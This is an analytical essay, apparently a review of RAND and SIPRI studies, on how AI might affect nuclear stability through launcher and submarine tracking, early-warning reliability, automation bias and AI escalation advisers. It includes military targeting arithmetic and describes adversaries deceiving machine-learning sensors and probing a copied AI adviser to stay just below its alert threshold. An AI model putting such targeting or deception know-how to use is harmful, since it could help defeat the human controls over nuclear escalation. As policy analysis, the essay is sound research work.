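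Other disputes were about what AI could do, including the one between the San Francisco subgroups over tracking retaliatory forces. The dispute over AI advisers was also partly moral, since someone who thinks only humans should make nuclear decisions would still object if the AI performed better.

None of the three camps holds both that AI will become highly capable and that governments will react sensibly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the case for this view. Armed forces test their systems rigorously, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about AI could therefore make governments more careful.

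The article allows that some governments may not be careful, but argues that a state is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when it has more confidence in its second-strike capability. This is a plausible answer to the Alarmists about states with large, well-protected arsenals, but it does little to answer them about states that already doubt their forces would survive, which are the most likely to panic.

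Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were under-represented, and the distinction also helps in judging how much that mattered. A more typical group of engineers might have been more sceptical about tracking systems and AI advisers. But engineers have no special expertise in how a frightened government would behave, and their doubts about the technology would not have undermined the argument that a rival only has to believe it works.

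## Could AI make hidden nuclear forces easier to destroy?

AI could make mobile missiles easier to find, but an attacker also has to hit them before they move, which probably requires weapons stationed close by. Missile submarines look safer, except where a small fleet must pass through narrow waters. Experts in both workshop series thought fear of an ability to destroy hidden forces could do harm well before anyone had it.

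### Finding a mobile launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete several steps before it drives away. A satellite or drone must be watching the right area. An analyst or a program must tell the launcher from other trucks and from decoys, and combine the sighting with other intelligence to judge where it is going. The position must reach a commander who is willing to attack. A weapon must then fly there, adjusting for any movement of the launcher during the flight, and the attacker must check whether the strike worked. Armed forces call this the targeting cycle. The German researcher Frank Sauer writes in Boulanin's volume that automation can speed up any stage of the cycle.

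AI should help most with recognising launchers and combining data. Air defences have used automatic target recognition since the 1970s, but according to Boulanin it improved slowly because designers had to supply examples of each target against every likely background and in all weathers. Deep learning could simplify this, and generative adversarial networks can make realistic artificial pictures for training. Such pictures would help an attacker recognise missile launchers, since it is unlikely to have thousands of photographs of a rival's camouflaged launchers.

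Faster analysis would help too. The US military's Project Maven used machine learning to sort through drone video from Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Jean-Marc Rickli, a contributor to Boulanin's volume, writes that the aim was to let soldiers process the video two or three times faster. Russian or Chinese missiles would be a harder target than insurgents because Russia and China could shoot down the drones, while insurgents could do little about them. Cheap autonomous drones might reduce this problem, since the attacker could afford to lose some, but software can only recognise a launcher if a sensor has captured it in an image.

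In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use AI to target the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. Its programs would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for the crews of B-2 bombers. Geist and Lohn say the AI of that period struggled with such tasks. In 2018 they still considered the necessary work of recognizing targets and combining data "forbiddingly difficult", but thought it plausible that AI would be somewhere between useless and fully effective.

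### Hitting it before it moves

Even if an attacker knew exactly where a launcher was, the launcher could move while the weapon was in flight. RAND researchers modeled this problem, accounting for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the distance at which each could destroy a launcher. Geist and Lohn published some of the results. An attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads to cover one launcher if they arrived on Trident II missiles after a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. But one or two nuclear cruise missiles with a yield of only 30 kilotons would be enough if the attacker fired them from close by.

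A small warhead fired from nearby can do better than a large one fired from far away, and a simple calculation, which is not RAND's, helps to explain why. If a launcher travels at 30 kilometres an hour and can go in any direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the attacker last saw it.

| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can have gone | Area in which it could be |
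|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | about 3 square km |
| 5 | 2.5 km | about 20 square km |
| 10 | 5 km | about 79 square km |
| 30 | 15 km | about 707 square km |

Launchers mostly keep to roads or firm ground, so these areas are upper limits for that speed. On a single road without junctions, a launcher would be somewhere along a ten-kilometre stretch after ten minutes. Doubling the speed would make the possible area four times as large.

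Delay therefore matters as much as recognition. If analysts take 20 minutes to find the launcher in a satellite image and the missile takes another ten to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere within an area of about 707 square kilometres. A program that cuts the analysis to two minutes shrinks that area to about 113 square kilometres, even if it is no better than the analysts at recognising launchers. Even instant analysis would leave about 79 square kilometres to cover, because the launcher could still move during the missile's ten-minute flight.

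An attacker can shorten the remaining delay by moving its weapons closer or by sending them new information in flight. RAND's chart measures this delay in minutes from the last update on the target's position, and shows the American Minuteman III missile with and without an in-flight update. A weapon could also search for the launcher on arrival. AI could improve that kind of guidance, but Geist and Lohn thought it would have to be extremely sophisticated to greatly reduce the number of weapons needed. They expected AI to overcome some of the limits in the model fairly soon, but expected others to remain in 2040.

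Nobody outside RAND can check these numbers, because the model comes from unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. Geist and Lohn do not give the launcher's speed or the probability of destroying it that counts as "high assurance". The general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures, since anyone can work out that a moving target is harder to hit after ten minutes than after two.

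The figures are also for a single launcher, but an attacker hoping to escape retaliation would have to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time. On RAND's numbers, destroying 100 launchers would take 300 W88 warheads. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and the attempts were independent, ten would survive on average. Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. A very good tracking system could therefore still leave the attacker facing nuclear retaliation.

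Stationing weapons close to the launchers is also dangerous. Geist and Lohn point out that the target state would be extremely alarmed to see such forces around its borders, and might think it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker would be under pressure too, because its chance to strike would last only minutes. But the need to station weapons nearby might make a disarming strike easier to see coming, and it gives states something concrete to restrict by agreement.

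### Can the owner deceive the search?

At RAND's San Francisco workshop, the subgroup dominated by nuclear-security experts thought that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. The subgroup that included a specialist in generative adversarial networks replied that most machine-learning techniques are inherently vulnerable to deception, so states could use deception to keep their launchers hidden. Geist and Lohn do not give the nuclear experts' reasons, so it is hard to tell whether those experts had an answer to this objection.

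The AI specialists' argument is strong because the launchers' owner does not have to deceive the search every time. Saving a tenth of the launchers may be enough to deter an attack. The search's failures are also unlikely to be independent, although the calculation above assumed they were. A decoy or disguise that fools a program in one place may well fool it in others, and so save many launchers at once. Geist and Lohn add that an enemy can manipulate a program's input without access to the program.

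Deceiving a program with a doctored picture is easier than hiding a missile launcher. In the best-known experiments, the researchers could change any part of the image. The owner of a launcher can disguise the vehicle, but cannot control the whole scene or choose which sensors the enemy uses. A disguise that works against a camera may not work against radar, and human analysts may still check the most important sightings. The searcher can also use generative adversarial networks to produce training pictures, as Boulanin describes, so these networks do not clearly favour the owner.

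The owner also cannot reliably test its deception. It can try its decoys on its own programs, but it cannot see how its rival's programs would respond. It might therefore feel vulnerable when it is well protected, or feel safe when it is vulnerable.

The policy specialists at RAND's Arlington workshop suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network instead of the AI. This approach doesn't depend on the details of machine learning, because a tracking program is of little use if its satellites stop working or cannot send their data home. But it would be risky in a crisis, because a state may regard an attack on its sensors as the start of a war. Sauer notes that the United States indicated in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, that it might use nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. He expected attacks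 on early-warning and control systems to be among those that could prompt such a response. Decoys carry less of this risk, since a state can use them on its own territory without attacking anything.

Geist gave deception more weight in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, but this did not reverse his earlier position. In 2018, he and Lohn had already acknowledged that deception might restore a state's trust in its retaliatory forces. They did not say whether deception was more likely to restore that trust than tracking was to undermine it.

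### Could drones expose submarines?

Rickli argued that nuclear deterrence became stable only once states had put nuclear missiles on submarines, since only the commander of each boat knew where it was. He thought AI might change this "dramatically" by combining information from many sensors and guiding underwater drones that could chase submarines, though he conceded the technology was not yet mature.

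Drones suit such a search because they can stay at sea for months, go where it would be dangerous to send a crew, and cost little enough for a navy to buy many of them. Boulanin cites David Hambling's 2016 briefing *The Inescapable Net* for the view that large numbers of drones would make submarines obsolete as a deterrent. The United States was already developing cheap underwater gliders and had built Sea Hunter, an autonomous surface ship that Sauer thought might be able to detect and pursue missile submarines.

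According to Boulanin and colleagues, experts in naval warfare regarded the idea with "extreme scepticism". They cite only one article, by J. Gates in the *RUSI Journal* in 2016, which is not a survey of naval opinion. But the objections are substantial. Sea water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors use to detect submarines. Few of the sensors that a drone can carry would detect a deeply submerged submarine, and those have a short range. Boulanin concluded in 2019 that drones would need major advances in power supply, communications and sensors before they could revolutionise the search for submarines.

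Better software could help with part of this, for example by picking out a faint submarine noise from the sounds of ships and whales. But it cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor or recharge a drone's battery. Most of the limits Boulanin lists concern physical equipment, which may improve much more slowly than AI.

The size of the ocean makes the search harder still. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone can detect a submarine up to ten kilometres away. Each drone then covers about 314 square kilometres, so a patrol area of one million square kilometres would require at least 3,200 drones. If the range is only one kilometre, the number rises to more than 318,000. A strait 40 kilometres wide would require a line of only two drones at the longer range and 20 at the shorter. A tenfold increase in range therefore cuts the number of drones needed in the open ocean by a factor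 of a hundred, but a navy can guard a strait even with short-range sensors.

Boulanin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without doing a calculation. They expected submarines in the open ocean to remain extremely difficult to detect, but thought that drones could watch the narrow passages a submarine must go through to reach its patrol area. The drones could alert their own side to a passing submarine, or discourage it from coming that way.

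AI that made submarines easier to find would matter most to countries with few missile submarines and predictable routes. Boulanin and colleagues name China, France, India and the United Kingdom, and add that Russia and the United States might have some cause for concern because they have far fewer such submarines than during the Cold War. If a country has only one boat on patrol, an enemy that finds it has found the whole force hidden at sea, while a country with ten on patrol could lose one and still have nine to retaliate with.

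Unless it strikes immediately, an attacker that detects a submarine at a chokepoint has to follow it into open water, perhaps for weeks. Navies already have procedures for shaking off a pursuer, and Boulanin and colleagues considered trailing a submarine much harder than watching a strait. To destroy a fleet's patrolling submarines in a surprise attack, the attacker would have to follow all of them at once. A barrier of drones is therefore more likely to restrict where a small fleet can go, or to make its owner nervous, than to let an enemy eliminate it.

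Autonomy might also help a state to hide its weapons. A nuclear-armed underwater drone would rarely have to return to port, so an enemy would have fewer chances to start tracking it. Boulanin and colleagues include unmanned submarines among the technologies that could make a state more confident in its deterrent. But it would be harder for people to keep direct control of the weapon.

### Conventional strikes and missile defences

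An attacker might not need nuclear weapons to destroy nuclear forces. In RAND's model, conventional weapons with flight times of only a few minutes could be a practical option against mobile launchers. AI might also help accurate conventional weapons destroy missiles in hardened silos. Geist and Lohn thought this especially destabilising, because a leader could threaten a conventional attack much more believably than a nuclear one.

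They describe three ways such a threat could lead to nuclear war. The threatened state might fire its missiles before it lost them. It might survive a failed attempt to disarm it and retaliate. Or the crisis might cause someone to use a nuclear weapon by accident. The second possibility shows why a disarming strike is not safe even with conventional warheads, since the state under attack may still respond with nuclear weapons.

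Boulanin and colleagues list several weapons that AI could improve for attacks on nuclear forces, including missiles that are better at getting through air defences, stealthy combat drones, and hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. AI could also help with cyberattacks on the systems leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Sauer adds that drone swarms might one day search for dispersed mobile launchers, though the American programmes he discusses were still at an early stage in 2019.

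Conventional weapons could threaten nuclear stability even if they were never used against nuclear missiles. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who wrote for Boulanin's volume, thought this might be the greatest nuclear risk from military AI. Autonomous weapons could allow one side to win a conventional war very quickly. A nuclear-armed state that feared such a defeat might plan to launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thought a first strike was unlikely. He also pointed out that the danger came from the speed of the fighting, so fast weapons without autonomy could have the same effect.

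A missile defence that could not stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the missiles left after a disarming strike. If a country can intercept 20 missiles and its enemy fires 100, at least 80 get through. But if the country first destroys 90 of them on the ground, it may be able to stop the other ten. Missile defence therefore makes a tracking system that misses a tenth of its targets much more threatening.

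AI could make missile defences better at detecting and identifying incoming threats. Boulanin also suggested that drones could serve as decoys or flying mines. But attackers can use AI too, for example to help their missiles navigate despite attempts to jam their guidance. He concluded that such countermeasures could cancel out many of the gains, which is one reason he did not expect a revolution in nuclear strategy.

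Whether missile defence is destabilising also depends on what it protects. Defending a country's cities from retaliation gives its rival reason to worry, while defending missile silos makes a disarming strike less attractive. Geist and Lohn describe Mozyr, a Russian silo-defence system meant to make enemy warheads explode a short distance from a silo so that the missile inside survives. Better recognition software in such a system would strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate without threatening any other country's.

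### Is it enough to believe that AI can find the missiles?

The Alarmists argued that a tracking system is destabilising even if it only seems to work. Geist and Lohn extend this to nuclear strategy as a whole, where they think beliefs about AI matter at least as much as what it can do. A state has reason to assume the worst about a rival's system, because it could lose its deterrent if it underestimates that system.

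Rickli calls misperception of a rival's AI the biggest current challenge from AI to nuclear deterrence, but he quotes Geist and Lohn in support, so his agreement is not independent evidence. Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI might cause more misperception than earlier technologies because it is software, which is hard to assess from outside. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo or a squadron of bombers, but a program that analyses images might become much better in a year without any visible change in the rival's forces.

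The best historical support comes from missile defence. In the final years of the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed missile technologies to defeat American defences that did not yet exist. Geist and Lohn also believe that fear for its mobile missiles has influenced Russia's return to large silo-based ones. This is weaker evidence about AI, since Russia was also worried about American accuracy, missile defences and conventional weapons. Not everyone in Russia shared the fear, and the title of a 2016 Russian military article that they cite describes the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike on Russia as dubious.

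The argument is also unclear about what a state will do if it fears a disarming strike. Geist and Lohn say it might strike first or might give way in a crisis without a fight, but their theory does not show which is likely. Boulanin and colleagues list further responses, some far more dangerous than others: competing in AI, enlarging or modernising the arsenal, changing nuclear doctrine, putting weapons on higher alert, and automating the decision to launch.

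A state that expects its rival to be able to track its missiles in ten years has time to build more launchers, make decoys or move some missiles to submarines. These measures may feed an arms race, but they do not require anyone to fire a missile in a crisis, and some would reduce the pressure to do so. A state has fewer options if it thinks its rival can already find its missiles and may be about to attack.

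Even then, striking first would usually be a bad choice. If the rival has submarines at sea, they will survive the strike and can retaliate. To strike first, a leader would have to believe that war was coming anyway and that firing first would reduce the damage. Preparing to launch on warning would look more attractive, because it avoids starting a war on suspicion alone, but it would leave the state more exposed to a false alarm.

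The belief that a tracking system works is therefore enough to encourage an arms race, and probably enough to make some states keep their missiles on higher alert. It is much less likely to cause a first strike by itself. A state may also stay calm because it wrongly thinks its missiles are well hidden, and a rival that can actually track them might then be tempted to attack.

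## Would AI make early warning of an attack safer?

AI could probably make false alarms rarer, which both workshop series counted as a possible benefit. Whether this would make nuclear war less likely depends on how people treat the remaining false alarms. Participants in the SIPRI workshops disagreed about that.

### The case for better warning

According to Geist and Lohn, one lasting cause of nuclear risk is the conflict between being ready to launch under attack and avoiding a launch on a false alarm. More reliable warning could let a government stay ready to retaliate with less risk of responding to a false alarm.

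Boulanin and colleagues write that machine-learning programs could recognise objects in sensor data more reliably, find connections across large and varied sets of intelligence, and estimate whether a rival was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Commanders would then have a clearer picture and perhaps more time to decide.

Faster detection can give leaders only a little more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysis takes four, cutting the analysis to one minute adds three minutes. Predicting an attack before launch could in principle give them days, but is much harder. A program can learn to recognise a missile launch from the many test launches that sensors have recorded, but it has no comparable record of states preparing a nuclear attack, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Geist and Lohn thought wargames and simulations might partly fill this gap, and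 pointed out that human judgement is limited by the same lack of experience.

Commanders could also lose the time that AI saves them. Boulanin and colleagues describe a paradox in which armed forces adopt AI to make better decisions under time pressure, but this speeds up war, so commanders have less time and need even more automation.

Geist and Lohn describe a more ambitious hope, based on better intelligence in general. If states found it harder to prepare an attack in secret, threats would be less plausible and allies would be easier to reassure. The United States could then manage with a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its enemies. But this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, rivals to have benign intentions, and officials to be right to trust their systems. These conditions are demanding, and if rivals did have benign intentions, much of the danger would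 already be gone. Reducing false alarms would be useful even if none of these conditions were met.

They also warn that confidence could be "a mixed blessing", because an aggressor that believed it could predict escalation might risk provocations that uncertainty would otherwise have prevented. For example, a government whose software estimates that its rival is nowhere near using nuclear weapons might seize a disputed island that it would otherwise have left alone. This is a good objection to systems that forecast a rival's behaviour, but a much weaker one to systems that only detect missiles, because a government that knows no missiles are in the air still knows little about how its rival would react to an invasion.

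### Would operators trust the machine too much?

Participants in Stockholm and New York debated a modern version of the 1983 alarm that Petrov judged false. In their scenario, an early-warning system based on machine learning wrongly reports an attack, and the military command has minutes to decide whether to launch.

Some participants thought automation bias would make a warning system that had learned from data more dangerous than one following hand-written rules. The learned system would detect missiles better, so its operators might regard it as safer and see no need to check its reports. In SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin, the disarmament researcher John Borrie notes that automation bias has caused accidents in fields from aviation to medicine. He doubts that operators can be counted on to be as sceptical as Petrov was, now that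 people take the reliability of smartphones and voice assistants for granted.

A calculation with invented figures, which come from neither institute, shows why scepticism would still be necessary. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but produces one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so still only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. An operator would see a false alarm about once a decade, and many would never see one.

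The result is different in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack during one tense month is 2 per cent. About one in five alarms from the older system would then be real, compared with about seven in ten from the improved system. Some additional trust in the improved system would therefore be reasonable rather than bias. But about three in ten of its alarms would still be false, at a time when leaders would be most inclined to believe them.

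The number of false alarms is a poor measure of safety by itself. If false alarms become ten times rarer and leaders become ten times more likely to act on each one, the risk of a mistaken launch stays the same. The remaining false alarms may also be harder to dismiss, because a better program might screen out implausible reports like the five missiles on Petrov's display, and the errors that got through would look more like a real attack.

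Operators can also trust a system too little. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, as a famous case of people overriding or ignoring an automated air-defence system because of mistaken assumptions. Telling officers to doubt the machine would therefore not be enough. In the first example above, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 999 times in 1,000 but would also dismiss the one real attack. Officers need a way to tell which alarms to doubt, which usually requires other evidence.

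### Can other systems catch the mistake?

A Russian expert replied that nuclear-armed states had learned from the 1983 Petrov incident. "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time," he said, and states that keep nuclear weapons on alert have procedures for dealing with them. He said these states would not authorise a launch on information from one system, or even one type of system, without checking it against others. Boulanin and colleagues infer that states using machine learning would probably combine several warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

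The false alarm of November 1979 supports him. According to Borrie, it was exposed because NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, could check its radars independently of the computer displaying the simulated attack. The United States built its warning network around different kinds of sensor so that a fault in one would not appear in the others. This was expensive, and the Soviet network did not always have the same protection.

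The benefit depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose, in another invented example, that two systems each wrongly report an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they will be wrong together only once in a million cases. But if a shared flaw causes one in ten of each system's errors, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

Machine learning could easily introduce such a flaw. Engineers would have to train it partly on simulated attacks, and as another chapter in the SIPRI volume notes, a simulation can produce only the data its model covers. Two quite different algorithms trained on the same simulation could learn the same mistaken idea of an attack. Boulanin and colleagues are therefore right to recommend different training data as well as different algorithms. Different sensors matter at least as much, since two programs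 analysing the same satellite image may both mistake a reflection for a missile.

Cross-checking also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each of two systems misses one real attack in 100, requiring both to agree before an alarm counts means missing about two in 100. A state with submarines safely at sea can accept this because it could still retaliate after a missed warning, but a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may prefer to act on a single alarm. Borrie adds that redundant equipment makes the whole network more complex, which can itself cause failures.

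If false alarms are routine, as the Russian expert's remark suggests, and none has led to a launch, the procedures must work fairly well. But each false alarm is also a chance for them to fail, and most false alarms presumably occur in calm periods, when officers have good reason to expect a mistake. A long peacetime record is weaker evidence of how the same officers would behave during a war.

### What about states with fewer safeguards?

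Other participants answered that some nuclear-armed states might lack the money or the will for such precautions. An insecure state could rush machine learning into its warning and surveillance systems with little regard for the risks. They repeatedly gave North Korea as the example.

This objection applied more to the future than to the time of the workshops. Boulanin and colleagues thought a Petrov incident in North Korea, India or Pakistan unlikely except in a deep political crisis or an armed conflict, since these countries reportedly had no early-warning systems that could raise a false alarm, and their nuclear weapons were not operationally deployed and so would take time to prepare.

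AI might make some kind of warning affordable for governments that could not build a network of satellites and large radars. Such a government might buy commercial satellite pictures and use software to search them for signs of an attack. It would then receive alarms but lack independent sensors like those the United States used to identify its false alarm in 1979. The danger would be greatest if the government also started to keep its missiles ready to fire.

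### Failure or attack?

Some participants also objected to the Russian expert's confidence because the people who depend on warning and surveillance systems may lose track of what the systems are doing as they become more automated and complex. Boulanin and colleagues call this the out-of-the-loop control problem. In an emergency, an operator who has only been supervising a machine cannot regain an understanding of the situation quickly enough to respond properly.

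The American Patriot missile-defence system twice fired on friendly forces by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, despite human supervision. A Patriot crew protects a small area against aircraft and missiles, so its work differs from nuclear early warning, but both jobs involve watching a machine for long periods and then making a decision within minutes.

If the system behaved strangely during a nuclear crisis, its operators would also have to work out why. It might have a software fault, or an enemy might be feeding it false signals or attacking its computers. Even the designers of a machine-learning program often cannot explain its answers, so the operators might not find the cause in time. If they mistook a fault for sabotage, they might conclude that the enemy was blinding them before a strike, even if the system had not reported any missiles.

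Boulanin and colleagues recommend testing new systems to find their limits as well as their capabilities. They also suggest trials with real users that measure how well operators understand the situation and how they respond physically. Such trials can reveal a confusing display or an overworked crew, but they cannot fully reproduce the experience of an officer who believes the missiles may be real. Boulanin and colleagues also warn that automation often increases the need for sophisticated training, which is a problem for armed forces that hope to save on staff.

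### Keeping warning and launch apart

One expert concluded that the people who run early-warning systems should not be the people who authorise a launch. Borrie makes a similar argument about the systems themselves. He compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell in which detection and warning are one weight, missile launch is the other, and human assessment and decision are the bar between them. Both weights are already highly automated. He worries that AI will shorten the bar by taking over more of the assessment, and he insists that "the weights should not touch". Researchers who study accidents in complex systems have long warned that hidden connections between such parts can cause unexpected failures.

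The Soviet retaliation system of 1985, which Borrie calls Dead Hand and some other writers call Perimetr, came close to automating the decision to launch. Once the leadership had activated it, its sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as seismic shocks and radiation. If the system found them and had also lost contact with the high command, it passed the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. The final decision was still theirs, but Borrie quotes the journalist David Hoffman's suggestion that people drilled to follow a checklist would naturally carry it out.

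Soviet leaders apparently thought Dead Hand made them safer because guaranteed retaliation let them wait out an uncertain alarm instead of launching early. RAND's participants hoped for better warning for much the same reason. Dead Hand was also less prone to the error of 1983, because it detected explosions rather than missiles in flight. But it left the final decision to a few junior officers who would have lost contact with everyone above them.

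Separating the two jobs is sensible, but it would not by itself have changed the famous false alarms, because the jobs were already separate. Petrov could not launch anything, and neither could the NORAD officers who telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, one night in June 1980 to report 220 incoming missiles. They called back minutes later to say 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell President Carter, who would have had only minutes to decide, when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The people with the authority to launch depended entirely on what the officers told them.

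Separation therefore helps most when the people on the launch side can question the warning. They need to know which sensors have detected the attack, which have not, and how often the system has been wrong. If they receive only a program's conclusion that an attack is 98 per cent certain, they have little to question, however many officials pass the message along. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that trained analysts interpret the output of warning systems and that only humans authorise a launch. This would preserve Borrie's bar, provided the analysts have the time and evidence to dispute the system's output.

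### How far had AI entered warning systems?

At the time of the workshops, there was little public evidence on whether states were using machine learning for detection and early warning, but Borrie thought it would be surprising if none were. He inferred this from the technology's usefulness and from the American military's use of it elsewhere, as in Project Maven's analysis of drone video. Boulanin mentioned another American project, in which the Office of Naval Research tried to infer intentions and threats from surveillance pictures. The project was experimental and intended for conventional forces, but he thought states could adapt such work for nuclear purposes.

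There were also reasons to expect slow progress. Weapon developers test their systems extensively, and engineers struggle to verify a program whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The American armed forces were still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations in 2016, and reportedly replaced them only in 2019. North Korea was the participants' main example of a reckless adopter, but the North Korean research on AI for warning and surveillance that Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 covered detecting intruders in computer networks and helping robots to recognise obstacles, and none of it covered detecting missiles.

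## Could AI draw leaders into nuclear escalation?

AI could push leaders towards nuclear war by advising them badly, by helping someone deceive them, or by leaving one side much weaker in a conventional war. It could do so even without the ability to launch a weapon. Participants in SIPRI's workshops doubted that these dangers would lead to nuclear use unless a serious crisis was already under way, though they disagreed about false alarms.

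### RAND's trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that the United States would let AI control its nuclear launchers or command systems directly. They worried more about AI as an adviser, since programs, simulations and data analysis already inform human decisions. They expected that AI would "almost certainly" gain influence over whether a country goes to war, escalates or even launches.

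Geist and Lohn based their expectations for 2040 on AlphaGo and the successors they imagined for it. They thought that commanders who had seen such a program outplay humans in parts of a military wargame would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of their human advisers.

That trust could be misplaced, because a wargame is built on its designers' assumptions about a nuclear crisis, which nobody can check against a real nuclear war. A program that always wins has learned to win under those assumptions. Human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either, but the people they advise know that, while they can mistake a program's long record of wins for experience.

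At the San Francisco workshop, some participants wanted to keep advice on nuclear matters under strictly human control, and others called this unrealistic. Both could be right, since wanting governments to keep this control doesn't mean expecting them to. Some participants were also convinced that people would not let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Geist and Lohn write that this divide seemed to be generational, so the people in charge by 2040 might give up some control more readily. They call this anecdotal and give no ages or numbers. If the AI specialists were also younger than the nuclear specialists, profession could explain the divide just as well as age.

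Good experiences with everyday programs are a poor guide to how far leaders can trust AI advice in a nuclear crisis. Everyone involved in a navigation app wants the driver to arrive, but a nuclear enemy may want the advice to be wrong. It might hack the computers and change the advice before it reaches the screen. It might also use the kinds of deception that worried the Subversionists, such as timing its public statements to lead the AI to the conclusion it wants. Testers can look for such weaknesses, but Geist and Lohn call it an "impossibly tall order" to foresee everything an enemy might try.

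Much of the danger from a missile-tracking system comes from an enemy overrating it. Geist and Lohn thought an AI adviser would do more harm if the state using it overrated it than if an enemy did. A reliable adviser could make war less likely by preventing human mistakes, but leaders would need a way to know it was reliable.

### Giving the enemy a copy

Geist and Lohn describe one "highly optimistic" possibility, in which a state shares its advisory program with its adversary. If Russian officials could run the program that advised an American president on escalation, they could see which actions it would treat as grounds for a military response and would be less likely to provoke one by mistake. Geist and Lohn thought sharing the program might calm fears and make miscalculation nearly impossible.

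Geist and Lohn base the idea on a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. A government cannot be sure of keeping its adviser secret, so it should build one that could survive exposure. Once it has done that, sharing the program should do little harm. They acknowledge that the enemy might still use its copy to go right up to the escalation threshold, or to look for ways to deceive the program.

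The comparison with codes is flawed. A good code's method can be public because its key remains secret, and the nearest thing an AI adviser has to a key is the intelligence it receives. If the United States shared only the program, Russia could not work out the program's advice on a particular day, but sharing the intelligence too would expose American sources.

The risk of deception is also greater than the rule suggests. Suppose the program recommends putting nuclear forces on alert whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 30 per cent. An enemy with a copy of the program could test thousands of combinations of troop movements and statements on it, and choose one that scores 29 per cent. Geist and Lohn would require the program to withstand such attempts before anyone used it, but they also say that nobody can do this kind of testing completely.

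Russia would also have to believe that its copy was genuine and that the president would follow the advice. A government could hand over a mild version and use a harsher one, or ignore the program. The testing is the more practical part of the proposal, because a state that tests its adviser as if the enemy already had it will find more weaknesses, even if it never shares the program.

### Misread drones and forged videos

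SIPRI's participants considered two ways AI might cause inadvertent escalation, where a state crosses an enemy's threshold without realising it. Both depend on ambiguity. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an autonomous drone looks much like a remotely controlled one, and that the same vehicle can often carry either sensors or weapons. States may also send drones where they would not risk a crew.

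An enemy could mistake a reconnaissance drone for an armed one, or suspect that a drone with conventional weapons was carrying a nuclear one. Participants did not think either mistake would be enough to cause nuclear escalation, at least in the near term. They took the possibility more seriously between Russia and the United States, because both were developing unmanned vehicles that might carry nuclear weapons, both kept nuclear forces on alert, and relations between them were very bad. Underwater vehicles seemed the most dangerous, since they are hard to identify with sensors and states have trouble signalling their intentions.

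One participant imagined Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk picking up an unknown object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States raises its own alert. But the object is an underwater sensor that a non-nuclear American ally has lost control of without telling Washington.

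Boulanin and colleagues call this scenario a remote possibility, and it ends with two countries on alert, short of a launch. AI plays a fairly small part, mainly by leaving no crew on board to identify themselves. A prompt message from the ally could stop the sequence, so the scenario is a better argument for communication between governments than for restrictions on AI.

An American participant thought drones would lead to more "grey zone" conflict, meaning military operations without a declared war, but not to more escalation. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it after about a week, without serious damage to relations. Boulanin and colleagues are confident that the seizure of a submarine with a crew would have gone differently. But one peacetime incident is limited evidence. States may also send more drones close to each other's most sensitive bases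 if losing one has few consequences.

In the other inadvertent scenario, a third party uses AI to forge video or audio. Boulanin and colleagues cite an example from the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick in which a forgery convinces Americans that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. American nuclear doctrine might allow the United States to respond with nuclear weapons, and people online begin asking whether it will. Another forgery then appears to show American nuclear forces going on high alert, which gives other countries a reason to do the same.

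Boulanin and colleagues judged that forgeries were unlikely to be enough to cause nuclear use, because nuclear-armed states should have the intelligence resources to expose them eventually. But forgeries could raise tension very quickly. Participants from India and Pakistan, in particular, worried that some states would be better prepared than others, which matters because a crisis can start even if only one state believes a forgery.

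Participants also wondered who would make such forgeries. Some suggested armed groups that benefit from hostility between nuclear powers, such as Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group that reportedly wants to keep tensions high between India and Pakistan. Whether such groups could do it was debatable, because they would need data and expertise to make convincing forgeries and an effective campaign to spread them. Widely available image, voice and video generators have since removed much of the technical difficulty, but spreading a forgery and getting it past a government's intelligence analysts are still hard.

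### Two reasons to escalate deliberately

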